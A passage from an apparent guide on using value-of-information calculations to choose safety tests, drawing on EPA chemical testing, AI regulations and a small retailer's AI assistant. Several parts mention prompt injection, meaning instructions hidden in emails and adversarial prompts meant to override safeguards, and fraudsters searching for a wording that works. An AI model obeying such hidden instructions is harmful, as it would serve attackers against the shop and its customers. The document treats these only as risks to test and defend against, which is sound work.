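The greater danger is false precision. If the prior could be anywhere from 15% to 45%, the value of that test ranges from about $5,040 down to $620, and reporting only "$3,080" hides that range. An owner who already wants to run or avoid a test can also adjust the guesses until the result supports that choice, just as a team can with ratings. Writing down the ranges and the reasons for them before calculating makes such adjustments easier to notice.

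## Where has value of information been used to choose safety tests?

Chemical regulators have a much larger version of the retailer's problem. About 42,000 chemicals are in active commercial use in the United States, and only 15% have data from standard toxicity tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 draft report, *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs*. The usual tests are too slow to close the gap. One rodent cancer study uses 860 animals, takes five years and costs $2 million to $4 million, according to *Recommended approaches in the application of toxicogenomics to derive points of departure*. The US National Toxicology Program has averaged 12 such studies a year since the 1970s.

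The EPA used value of information to find out whether the greater speed of a test it had developed made up for its lower precision.

### A five-day test against a two-year one

In the quick test, laboratory staff dose rats for five days and measure gene activity in 12 tissues. They look for a dose that causes no coordinated change, convert it to a human dose and divide by a safety factor, which was 300 for one industrial chemical. The result is a daily amount unlikely to harm people. Harrill (2024), in *The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product*, estimates that this costs about $200,000 and takes under a year. The traditional route, a two-year rodent study followed by a full health assessment, costs about $4 million and takes eight years. In earlier studies, doses estimated from gene activity closely tracked those from long-term tests, with a correlation of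 0.825.

EPA compared the two using a method from *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022). The method is an EVSI calculation that counts the costs of illness and controls to society, including the harm people suffer while the regulator waits for the result.

The calculation requires a rule for how the regulator acts, so EPA imagined two regulators. One restricts a chemical if the health savings exceed the cost of the restrictions. The other restricts it whenever the risk exceeds a fixed level, regardless of cost.

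The final study, *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024), covers 360 scenarios, 180 for each regulator, up from 306 in the draft. For the regulator who weighs costs against benefits, the quick test was best in 82% of scenarios and running neither test was best in 18%, compared with 81% and 19% in the draft. For the regulator with a fixed limit, no test was worthwhile in 7.2% of scenarios. Of the remaining scenarios, the quick test ranked first in 89% by net value and in 99% by net value per dollar.

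### Why waiting cost so much

In Harrill's example, a chemical causes $10,000 a year in health costs for each of 100,000 people. Restricting it after two years instead of five saves $3 billion, far more than either test costs.

The table shows the scenario with medium exposure for the first regulator, over 20 years. Adding the loss from waiting back to the net value gives what each test would have been worth if its result had arrived immediately.

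| | Five-day study | Two-year study |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the result arrived at once | $112 billion | $143 billion |
| Loss from waiting for it | $11 billion | $169 billion |
| Net value | $101 billion | −$26 billion |

In this scenario, the two-year study's better information is worth about $31 billion more than the quick test's, but waiting for it costs an extra $157 billion. *Value of Information Case Study* (Paoli, 2023) reports draft results in which the two-year study had a negative net value in 48% of the first regulator's scenarios, compared with 19% for the quick test.

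The value can be this negative only if the regulator would otherwise have acted at once. At high exposure, the chemical is so likely to do serious harm that the first regulator should restrict it immediately, and even waiting less than a year wastes billions. The same reasoning applies to the owner's decision about refunds outside policy, because the $2,000 control is worth buying whatever a test would find.

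These figures also depend on the regulator leaving the chemical unrestricted during the test. A regulator who could restrict it provisionally, then lift the restriction after a reassuring result, would lose much less by waiting. The retailer can similarly launch with a control in place and remove it if the test is reassuring, so a slow test could be more useful to the retailer than to EPA's hypothetical regulator.

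The two-year study had a higher net value than the quick test in some of the second regulator's scenarios. In one with low exposure, the study's net value was $5.0 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for the quick test. But $4 million pays for either one two-year study or 20 quick tests. If 20 similar chemicals are waiting, the quick tests are worth about $44 billion together, so they are the better use of a fixed budget.

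### What the reviewers questioned

Outside experts called the general approach scientifically sound but questioned several inputs to the draft (*Report of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Board of Scientific Counselors*, 2024). The most important was the assumption that nobody knows anything about a chemical before testing it. Few chemicals have no data, and toxicologists can often roughly estimate toxicity from a chemical's structure. A better starting estimate could change which test is worth running.

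The panel also wanted EPA to justify the eight years, since a streamlined assessment might take six. The final study tried 6, 8 and 14 years for the traditional test and six months to two years for the quick one, and the overall result barely changed. Other weaknesses are harder to resolve by trying different values. EPA had estimated the quick test's uncertainty from only 12 chemicals, compared with 600 for the traditional test. The draft took the cost of controls from air pollution rules, although its toxicity figures were for chemicals that people take in by other means, such as drinking water.

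EPA had compared only two options. The panel mentioned a 90-day animal study and estimates based on similar chemicals as alternatives. It suggested that better exposure data might often be cheaper to get than more toxicity tests. It also warned against treating the result as a reason to abandon the traditional test everywhere.

The panel commented that if the two tests give similar answers, preferring the much faster and cheaper one "would seem to be an obvious conclusion". The model did add the finding that this preference holds even if the quick test is noticeably less precise. But someone with a few rough figures for exposure and health costs could have made the same choice in an afternoon.

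The record doesn't show that the analysis changed EPA's decision. EPA formally adopted the quick test in March 2024, after the draft but before the final report. EPA also didn't use value of information to choose which chemicals to test, the decision that most resembles the retailer's. That choice still depends on nominations from representatives of federal, state and tribal bodies, who explain their reasons. EPA aimed to release three to five assessments a year. At five a year, assessing the roughly 36,000 chemicals without standard data would take more than 7,000 years.

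### How the best test depends on the decision

Twenty years before the EPA study, *Tiered Chemical Testing* (Yokota, Gray and colleagues, 2004) applied value of information to a voluntary EPA programme on risks to children. In the pilot phase, the EPA asked manufacturers to test 23 chemicals in tiers, each adding more information. Someone therefore had to decide whether the existing data were adequate or another tier was worth its cost and delay.

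Yokota and colleagues compared three rules for choosing controls. The first maximises society's net benefit, the second imposes the strictest control whose benefits still exceed its costs, and the third controls exposure as far as technology allows while the lifetime cancer risk is above a set level. The best testing strategy differed between the rules, and where it did, the net benefits also differed greatly. They also found that the decision to run more toxicity tests depended heavily on exposure levels and the cost of controls.

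They also modelled a regulator who can't restrict a chemical without animal data on it. A test is valuable to that regulator even when the danger is already fairly clear, because the regulator needs the result to be allowed to act. A deployer whose supplier won't change anything without a documented failure is in a similar position.

Price, Hubbell and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, propose a simpler measure that avoids putting a price on health. They divide the cost of a test by the number of years in which its result supports correct decisions, with later years counting for less:

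Cost per correct decision = discounted cost of testing / discounted sum of the yearly chances of deciding correctly

In one example, a $5 million test takes 10 years and then leads to the right decision 90% of the time for the remaining 10 years of a 20-year period. At a 3% discount rate, the discounted number of correct decisions is 5.88, so each correct decision costs $0.85 million. The same formula can be used to calculate how an improvement would change this cost.

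| Change to the test | Cost per correct decision |
|---|---|
| None | $0.85 million |
| Always right instead of 90% | $0.76 million |
| Two years instead of ten | $0.42 million |
| $1 million instead of $5 million | $0.17 million |

Accuracy matters least here because a test that is right 90% of the time has little room to improve. Price and colleagues also found, in comparing five hypothetical tests, that cutting cost or duration fivefold often influenced the choice of test more than cutting uncertainty fivefold. Uncertainty mattered about as much when the regulator had to choose among several actions and small differences in risk decided which was right.

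This measure needs fewer inputs than value of information because it leaves out the cost of controls and the harm they prevent. It therefore gives every correct decision the same weight. A retailer using it could spend its whole budget on cheap, accurate tests for jokes about religion, even if other risks could cause more harm.

### PilotGate and when old evidence still counts

The closest equivalent for AI is PilotGate, the framework behind Srivastava's invented pilots in earlier sections. A company using it makes three decisions about a proposed use of AI: what the system may do during a pilot, whether the pilot deserves funding, and whether to expand afterwards. Each decision applies to a particular scope, which includes the system's authority, human oversight, transaction limit and volume.

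In PilotGate, the company rates failures, controls and consequences by level, then looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the ordinal ratings. It applies vetoes for certain problems and calculates losses in dollars separately. Whether it funds an eligible pilot then depends on the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for that pilot's design. For instance, it funds an $80,000 pilot of a tool that only recommends refunds because the pilot's EVSI is $151,051.

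The rule for reusing evidence is the most original part, and a small deployer could copy it without the rest:

- If the system gains authority or loses human oversight, the company has to test again.
- If the transaction limit rises, it also has to test again.
- If only the volume rises, old results may carry over to at most six times the tested volume, and only if the company states and checks its reasons for thinking they still apply.
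- A test of a control expires after 180 days, and a newer failure cancels an older pass.

The refund example shows why volume matters. Suppose 1% of refund requests are unsafe, each one that gets through costs $200, and the company accepts losses of up to $300,000 a year. At 300 cases a day, the expected annual loss with no control is 109,500 × 1% × $200 = $219,000, so the company doesn't need one. At 1,644 cases a day, the expected loss is $1,200,120, and the company must prevent 1 − $300,000 / $1,200,120, or about 75%, of it. The 600 daily reviews in the earlier example would prevent only 31%, so the company would need 1,451 a day. A successful pilot at the lower volume doesn't show whether the company can meet that requirement.

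Even a perfect test result may not bring the expected loss below the limit. Suppose reviewers at the pilot volume catch all 59 unsafe requests that testers planted. PilotGate still caps their assumed catch rate at the 85% in the company's plan. If the company expects them to be 85% as effective at the higher volume, the assumed rate falls to about 72%. With 1,451 reviews a day, the expected loss is then $434,826, which is still above the limit, so the company has to extend the pilot.

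The fixed loss limit can rule out the design with the highest net value. Among the designs Srivastava compares, automatic checks with escalation to staff have the highest net value, about $2.01 million a year, but their remaining expected loss of $333,033 exceeds the limit. Capping volume at 1,400 cases a day reduces the loss to $283,605 and the net value to $1.71 million. The company therefore gives up about $298,000 a year to reduce its expected loss by $49,000. That is a poor trade on expected value alone, though it could make sense if customers bear losses that the calculation omits.

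All the data behind these pilots and decisions are synthetic. The software passes 279 tests, so the code follows its own rules, but Srivastava reports not having tested whether the thresholds suit a real organisation. The sixfold volume cap, for example, is a policy choice not based on evidence. If the retailer adopted the cap, a staged release to 10% of customers could support an expansion to at most 60%, and the owner would have to measure again before expanding further.

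One calculation uses real benchmark results, though it concerns quality and cost, not safety. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) studies how to divide requests among language models on a budget. In one comparison, it estimates that missing information about the models' quality was worth roughly $35,000, while a randomised audit cost about $2.39. It also concludes that better information helps more than optimising more elaborately with the old information.

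### Early warning of dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments test the most advanced models for capabilities such as deceiving people or helping to build weapons. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how well such tests warn that a system has crossed a danger threshold. They place all dangers on one scale and assume that a test can miss a capability but never detect one that the system lacks. They estimate a system's danger as the highest level that any test has detected, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

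If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of a warning is:

Chance of a warning = 1 − *e*^(−*rd*)

Here *r* is the sensitivity of the tests and *d* is how far the system has passed the threshold. With *r* = 0.5, the chance of detection is 39% when the system is one level past the threshold, 50% at about 1.4 levels, and 63% at two levels. Doubling the sensitivity halves the distance for a 50% chance to 0.7 levels, so investing in more sensitive tests gives an earlier warning.

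If no tests cover a range of dangers just above the threshold, a system can pass through that whole range without becoming any more likely to trigger a warning. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current estimate of what systems can do and tests for much more severe dangers. The first kind tracks steady progress, and the second limits how late a warning can come if systems improve suddenly.

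*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) adds a testing budget. Its simulation runs from 2025 to 2030 and assumes that the length of task an AI system can complete doubles about every seven months. Doubling the length of a task roughly doubles the cost of testing it. Evaluators who run short of money drop the hardest tasks first, and the simulation measures how late they notice that a system can do tasks that take a person about two weeks.

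The effect of budget cuts on detection depended on how the results were analysed. With a weighted score, which adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight, cuts delayed detection and sometimes prevented it. With a curve relating success to task length, detection stayed reliable even after large cuts, because the curve can extend beyond the hardest task tested. However, the simulated systems follow exactly the kind of curve that the second method fits, which favours that method, and real systems may be less regular.

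Neither model assigns a monetary value to the harm or to what a decision-maker would do after a warning, so they can estimate how much sooner a better test would give a warning, but not whether that is worth the money. A retailer could still use the idea of the curve by ordering its scripted customers from mild to very persistent and recording where the assistant starts to give in, which is more useful than a single pass rate.

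### Why so few organisations use it

Medical research has used value of information the longest. *Economic evaluation of surgical insertion of ventilation tubes* said in 2014 that the method was well integrated into the UK's Health Technology Assessment Programme, which funds research on treatments. Uptake elsewhere has been slower. In 2017, *The INVEST project* found less support for using it to design clinical trials, perhaps because it requires more time, expertise and assumptions. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, from 2018, was still a pilot study of adding such estimates to how a US cancer research group sets its priorities.

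Value of information attracts people partly because it can show researchers when to stop. In January 2026, *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* added it as a criterion for deciding when to run further studies of how to conduct trials. The five existing criteria were unlikely to lead researchers to stop, because the evidence was so sparse. FMEA also lacks a stopping point.

The effort of modelling is an obstacle for large studies. The EPA combined exposure data on 1,578 chemicals with toxicity data on 608, hired a contractor and went through outside review. The retailer's version has four or five inputs and fits in a spreadsheet, so effort is a much smaller obstacle for a small deployer with one clear decision per risk. It becomes a bigger one if the owner tries to model every risk, overlap and delay at once.

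Disagreements about values are harder to avoid. EPA's figures include $69,530 a year for a case of autism and $110,000 for each year of life lost, and people who reject those figures have reason to reject the result. Yokota and colleagues found that changing the rule for acting could change which test was best, even with the same data. Mougan and colleagues expect regulators of advanced AI to have to make a value judgement about whether one evaluation is informative enough to justify a greater burden. Risk scores involve such judgements too, but a team can agree on a severity of 7 without discovering that its members would pay very different amounts to prevent the harm.

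The record is weakest on whether people who use the method make better decisions. EPA's billions are predictions from the same model used to recommend the quick test. Srivastava's gains come from invented companies, and Bova's warnings come from simulated systems. If the inputs are right, the test with the highest net value is the best choice almost by definition. Studies need to test whether real people with rough inputs choose better this way than by discussion or a simple checklist. Nobody appears to have published a field trial of this for AI. Such a trial could give two groups of deployers the same budget, have one use risk scores and the other value of information, and compare their losses a year later.

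## Which tests do laws and official guides expect of small deployers?

If the owner ranks tests by net value, one that the law requires could come last and get no money. The owner should therefore pay for legally required tests first, then divide what remains among the others, allowing for any overlap.

The law requires very little testing of a shop's customer-service assistant. Nearly all the detailed advice comes from voluntary guides, which a business must follow only if a contract requires it.

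### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

The EU AI Act gives providers and deployers different duties. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. The Act can also cover businesses outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

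A business that rents its model may legally be a provider as well as a deployer. If the retailer buys a finished assistant from a software company, it is a deployer. If it builds its own assistant on a rented model and runs it under the shop's name, it is probably the provider of the assistant, though not of the model.

The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. Answering questions about parcels and refunding jackets aren't on the list. If the assistant were high-risk, the retailer would have to do the following as its deployer:

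- follow the provider's instructions and put a competent person in charge of oversight
- make sure that any data it feeds in is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities if it seems dangerous
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them

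None of these duties is a test before launch. The provider has to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. This is a written assessment of who might be harmed, how, and what the deployer would do about it, so it doesn't require test conversations either.

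A deployer can take on the provider's duties by accident. If the retailer starts using its shop assistant to screen job applicants, for example, it becomes the system's provider, because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. The original provider must then share known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A small business should check its supplier's terms for such an exclusion before using a system for a new purpose.

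The European Union postponed the high-risk duties when it amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Cobalt notes that the delay does not cover the transparency duties.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting the AI literacy of staff | February 2, 2025 |
| Transparency, such as making clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
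| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Most of the relief for small firms is for those that develop high-risk systems. They can use a simplified form for their technical documentation and simplify parts of their quality management. Small deployers get less. Countries must consider a small firm's interests and economic viability when they set penalties. The AI literacy duty is also milder now, so a business must support its staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the duty was changed because the stricter version burdened smaller firms in particular.

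The amendment also lets deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for discrimination, but it doesn't require them to look. They can use this data only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. The retailer can test for unequal treatment with invented complaints in fluent and broken English, so it doesn't need anyone's sensitive data.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation still applies alongside the AI Act, and it expects businesses to test their security measures regularly where appropriate. For a shop with European customers, checking that the assistant can't open other people's orders is therefore the nearest thing to a compulsory test.

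### The United States

The best-known US guide, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. The 2023 version advises organisations to measure the most significant risks first, document any they can't or won't measure, and decide which risks to treat first by impact, likelihood and available resources. A small shop should keep a list of untested risks, since doing so costs almost nothing. Starting with the biggest risk is less helpful, because the retailer would test refunds outside policy even though the owner will buy the $2,000 control whatever the result.

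In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some duties but never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, so neither version is in force as of early December 2026.

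Colorado's replacement AI law requires much less than the original. According to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, it drops the general duty of care, the risk management programme and the impact assessments. The remaining duties are mainly to give notice before use, explain unfavourable outcomes and respect some consumer rights. They apply when software materially influences an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. Refunding a jacket is probably not such a decision. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

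Lawyers' summaries disagree about whether Colorado's new law still exempts small businesses. Alston & Bird reports that it has no exemption for small deployers. LawFuel reports a conditional exemption for employers with 40 or fewer staff, but tells readers to check the final text. A 25-person shop in Colorado that wants to screen job applicants with AI should check that text before relying on the exemption.

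Colorado's new AI law requires developers of the software it covers to tell deployers about the software's intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. A deployer could use this free information to better estimate which risks are likely before choosing tests.

### How Singapore's guide narrows the list

IMDA's January 2026 Starter Kit is much more specific about testing than either law. It covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are written to override an application's safeguards.

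To find the relevant risks, a business lists the common uses of its application, checks which of the five apply to each use, and asks whether each risk is material. IMDA generally counts a risk as material if a bad output could damage the business's reputation, get it into legal trouble, or affect safety or people's life opportunities. In IMDA's example of a medical chatbot, inaccuracy and bias matter most. Data leakage and attacks are less of a concern because only staff use the chatbot.

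CREX, a start-up that produces carbon reports for hotels, went through these steps with help from IMDA and Deloitte and cut its list from five risks to three. Its main worry was wrong emissions figures, followed by people manipulating the system into reporting zero emissions and by leaks of customers' data.

The same steps would barely shorten the retailer's list. A false promise about returns, a leaked address or biased refusals could all bring legal trouble, an offensive joke could damage the shop's reputation, and a hidden instruction could do both. The method works best for internal tools, where some of these risks don't apply, while all five will probably stay on the list for a public assistant that handles money and personal data.

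IMDA also offers a finer rating by severity and likelihood. Likelihood goes up if nobody reviews the outputs, if there are too many to review properly, or if users can type whatever they like, and all three apply to the retailer. These factors are a good checklist for estimating a prior, but turning them into high, medium and low ratings brings back the problems of risk matrices.

### Thresholds and hard gates

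IMDA tells businesses to set a passing mark before they test, so that they don't lower it just because the score is disappointing. They can change it later if they have evidence and write down the reason. For example, a business might accept more failures after adding a safeguard that limits the damage. If there is no obvious passing mark, the business can compare the application with human staff, similar products, the underlying model or the application's previous version. The retailer could check how often its employees gave wrong answers last year.

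IMDA reserves hard gates, the requirements an application must meet before launch, for severe or irreversible harm and for legal limits. It allows no failures on a test set of known prompts for illegal content or for subjects such as self-harm, and the developer must fix the application and retest it until it passes. An application that passes may still produce such content in response to a prompt outside the set.

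The owner should budget for hard gates (tests that block launch after a single failure) along with the compulsory checks, but should keep the number of gates small. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has only a 37% chance of passing all 100 prompts in a test. That standard may be strict enough for dangerous advice, but a shop that applied it to clumsy wording might never launch its assistant.

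Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate answers in areas such as security, specialised advice and politics. By default, an application passes if 95% of its responses are safe, which allows 80 unsafe ones. The rationale is that most users are harmless and no application can resist every creative attack. But a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialised advice, calls for investigation whatever the overall score.

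An overall score can hide poor results on one topic. If 400 of the 1,600 prompts were about security, an application could fail a fifth of them and still pass, provided it got everything else right. IMDA therefore advises breaking results down by topic and reading the failures.

The retailer shouldn't copy the 95% threshold, which Litmus applies to provocations by users of government chatbots. If the retailer accepted wrong answers to 5% of typical customers' questions, it would have 2,000 wrong answers a year, costing $50,000 at $25 each. The limit calculated earlier from its own costs is much stricter, at 0.8%.

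### Testing with limited resources

If a business can't afford a full set of tests, IMDA suggests running a suitable subset and investing in more if the results are poor. If it can afford the full set only once, it can then repeat the borderline cases. If the retailer has 200 scripted conversations, running them all five times would take 1,000 runs, while running them once and then repeating the 20 most doubtful ones five times would take 300. The repeats show whether a near miss sometimes becomes a failure, but the owner shouldn't count them in the failure rate, because they come from the hardest cases.

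A small subset is also easier to pass by luck. A 95% threshold allows one failure in 30 prompts, so an assistant that fails 10% of the time would pass almost one time in five.

IMDA's advice on very rare failures contains an error. According to a footnote, detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts per risk. That many prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

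Free test sets save money, but they mostly cover the things the retailer least needs to test. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* offers 100 prompts on hate, 100 on privacy, 251 on prompt injection (such as instructions hidden in emails) and 17,487 exam questions on subjects such as law and mathematics. None of the exam questions tests whether the assistant knows the shop's rule on sale items. In the Singapore pilot with 17 applications, testers rarely used off-the-shelf question sets except to check public-facing applications for harmful content (AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*). The retailer could use the hate prompts and spend its time writing questions about returns.

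IMDA's guide advises more testing where the stakes are higher, but it has no rule for dividing effort between the five risks, such as how to split 200 conversations between two risks that are both high. It also recommends a small test of risks that aren't material, as a basic precaution. Such a test can be worthwhile if the owner would otherwise go without a control, but not if the owner already plans to buy one. IMDA's materiality check doesn't separate these cases because it doesn't cover what the business would do with the result.

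Version 1.0 also leaves to future work the methods for testing agents, which take actions as well as write text. Singapore has a separate framework for managing the risks of agents and updated it with case studies in May 2026 (AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*). The retailer would need to read both documents, because its assistant issues refunds as well as answering questions.

### When is a test out of proportion?

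EU law also limits how much testing a regulator can demand, because the principle of proportionality requires any measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues drew on workshops organised by the European Commission's AI Office to work out what this could mean for tests of AI models.

- A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question. It should be realistic, specific to that risk, scientifically rigorous, and able to register meaningful changes in a model's performance.
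- It is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less of a burden. The burden includes money, staff time and interference with the business.
- It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh what the test reveals.

They wrote this for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who have a legal duty to evaluate them. The retailer has no such duty, so it has no required evaluation to challenge as disproportionate. It could still use the three conditions to compare tests it might buy. Suppose it has three offers to test for wrong answers about policy, with the same 30% prior, $50,000 loss and $8,000 control as before.

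| Test | Sensitivity | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's test | 80% | $1,000 | $2,080 |
| A consultant's test of the same quality | 80% | $1,500 | $1,580 |
| A specialist firm's larger test | 95% | $3,500 | $1,470 |

The consultant's test is unnecessary because the employee's test is just as informative and costs less. The other two tests meet all three conditions, assuming they are realistic and well made. Proportionality doesn't determine which of the two is better, but the employee's test has a net value $610 higher. The three conditions therefore help a deployer rule out bad options, and a deployer that can put a price on its decisions can also use net value to compare the rest.

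Mougan and colleagues also recommend testing in tiers, starting with cheap methods and using expensive ones only if the first results are worrying or unclear. For cyberattacks, for example, a regulator could start with HonestCyberEval, the simplified hacking test described earlier, and stop if the model can't complete it. If it can, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more vulnerabilities and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

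A shop can copy the tiers but has to interpret the results of cheap tests carefully. It is reassuring when a model fails to attack software, but a refund assistant that fails an easy question about returns has a flaw. Passing an easy question proves little, so a cheap first round of ordinary questions can end the testing early only if it turns up a failure.

Such a round is worth running if the chance that it settles the matter, multiplied by the cost of the larger test, is more than the round costs. Suppose ten quick questions cost $100 and reveal half of the flaws, all of which the $1,000 test would also have found. If the owner thinks there is a 30% chance of a flaw, the questions have a 15% chance of finding it. That saves $150 on average, or $50 after paying for the questions. If the owner thinks the chance of a flaw is 10%, the average saving is only $50, so going straight to the larger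 test costs less on average. The gain is bigger if the first round comes before anyone has designed the larger test, because design takes many of the hours.

Mougan and colleagues would weigh a test's burden against the size and capacity of the company that has to run it. This applies only partly to small deployers. A small shop has fewer customers, so the total harm may be smaller and it can reasonably choose cheaper tests. But a customer whose address leaks suffers the same harm whether the shop has 25 employees or 25,000, so the shop's size doesn't make an individual leak more acceptable. The EU similarly allows small providers of high-risk systems to use simpler quality management, but they must still ensure the required level of protection.

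The last tier is the hardest for a small deployer to copy. For serious risks, Mougan and colleagues want testing to continue until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate, in line with the EU's precautionary principle. A shop can't afford to test that thoroughly for a ruinous data leak, so it should restrict which orders the assistant can open rather than pay for another round of tests.

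## How would a small deployer triage its risks, step by step?

After paying for its hard gates and the checks the law requires, the retailer has $3,000 left for testing. At $40 an hour, that buys 75 hours of an employee's time, enough for two or three tests. The owner fills in one row for each of the six risk categories, with yearly figures for the loss and the control.

| Risk | Chance of a flaw (*p*) | Loss if present (*L*) | Cost of control (*c*) | Test sensitivity (*s*) | Cost of test | RPN | EVSI |
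|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds outside policy | 90% | $100,000 | $2,000 | 80% | $1,000 | 315 | $0 |
| Wrong answers about policy | 30% | $50,000 | $8,000 | 80% | $1,000 | 120 | $3,080 |
| Data leaks | 10% | $200,000 | $12,000 | 70% | $1,500 | 189 | $5,160 |
| Offensive content | 5% | $10,000 | $3,000 | 90% | $500 | 24 | $315 |
| Hidden instructions in emails | 60% | $60,000 | $10,000 | 50% | $1,000 | 392 | $0 |
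| Unequal treatment | 20% | $30,000 | $9,000 | 60% | $500 | 192 | $2,520 |

The first two rows repeat earlier figures, but three of the others need some explanation.

- For data leaks, the compulsory checks have already confirmed that the assistant can open only the logged-in customer's orders. It could still pass on things it is allowed to see, such as staff notes about a customer. The control is an employee who reads the 6,000 or so replies a year that contain personal details, at three minutes each.
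- For hidden instructions, the owner now allows for fraudsters who search for a rare wording that works. If about one wording in 145 does, 100 trials at $10 each have only a 50% chance of finding it.
- For unequal treatment, the loss is mostly the customers' money, from 400 wrongly refused refunds of $75 each. The control is an employee who reviews refusals.

The team rated whole categories in its FMEA, so the RPNs differ from the earlier scores for single failures, such as the 240 for late refunds. The last column uses the formula for a test of one flaw with one control.

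### Three ways to spend $3,000

Suppose the owner works down a list of tests sorted by RPN, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. The tests for hidden instructions and refunds come first and together cost $2,000. The test for unequal treatment costs another $500. The tests for data leaks and wrong answers are now too expensive, so the last $500 goes to offensive content. If the owner sorts the list by expected loss instead, they start with refunds and hidden instructions, skip data leaks because that test no longer fits the budget, and end with wrong answers.

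| Method | Tests bought | Total EVSI | Net value after paying $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPN order | Hidden instructions, refunds, unequal treatment, offensive content | $2,835 | −$165 |
| Expected-loss order | Refunds, hidden instructions, wrong answers | $3,080 | $80 |
| Best combination | Wrong answers, data leaks, unequal treatment | $10,760 | $7,760 |

An owner who follows either ranked list spends two-thirds of the money on tests that can't change a decision. Following the RPN list would be slightly worse than running no tests at all.

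Controls come out of a separate, much larger budget. Without tests, the owner would spend $32,000 a year on controls for refunds, hidden instructions, wrong answers and data leaks, and would accept the other two risks. Expected losses from those two bring the total to $38,500. With the best three tests, the expected total falls to $27,740, or $30,740 including the cost of the tests. Most of the saving comes from not buying controls the shop turns out not to need.

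These figures are invented, and were chosen so that the methods would give different results. The gap depends mainly on the cost of controlling the two largest risks. If the controls for refunds and hidden instructions cost $90,000 and $36,000 instead of $2,000 and $10,000, the owner would be undecided about both, and each test would be worth $7,200. Following the expected-loss list would then give the best combination of tests, worth $17,480, and following the RPN list would come within $245 of that. A deployer whose worst risks are expensive to control may therefore lose little by testing them first.

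Both lists also put the right risks at the top. The refund rules prevent an expected $90,000 of losses for $2,000, and checking emails prevents an expected $36,000 for $10,000, so the owner should pay for both controls immediately. The RPN list is less reliable further down. It ranks unequal treatment above data leaks and wrong answers, although on current estimates the control for unequal treatment would cost $3,000 more than it saves.

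The best combination of tests depends on the budget. With $1,500, the owner should test for wrong answers and unequal treatment, which together are worth $5,600. Testing for data leaks is the most valuable single test, but it would use the whole budget and is worth $5,160. With $2,000, the best pair is data leaks and unequal treatment.

### How wrong can the guesses be?

The data-leak test contributes almost half the value of the best combination, so the owner should check the estimates behind it first. The table shows how the test's EVSI changes when each estimate is changed alone.

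| Estimate | Figure used | EVSI if the true figure is half as large | EVSI if it is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw | 10% | $6,580 | $0 |
| Yearly loss | $200,000 | $6,160 | $0 |
| Cost of the control | $12,000 | $0 | $12,320 |
| Test sensitivity | 70% | $0 | Can't double, but $10,800 at 100% |

If leaks are likely or costly enough, the test is worth nothing, because the owner would keep the control even after a clean result. The test is worth most, about $7,900, when the chance of a flaw is 6%. Its value falls to $1,740 at 15% and to zero above about 17.5%.

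The test is worth its $1,500 price if the chance is between about 1% and 15%. The owner's 10% estimate could be almost nine times the true chance without changing the plan, but the plan would change if the true chance were more than about one and a half times the estimate. The other two tests are much safer choices. Testing for wrong answers is worth its price if the chance is between about 3% and 43%, and testing for unequal treatment is worth it between about 4% and 49%.

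Suppose three people privately put the chance of a data leak at 5%, 10% and 30%. Their average is 15%, which makes the test barely worth buying. They should find out why one of them said 30% before spending $1,500 on it. If the average rises to 20% after the discussion, the owner should skip the test, buy the control, and spend the $1,500 on something else.

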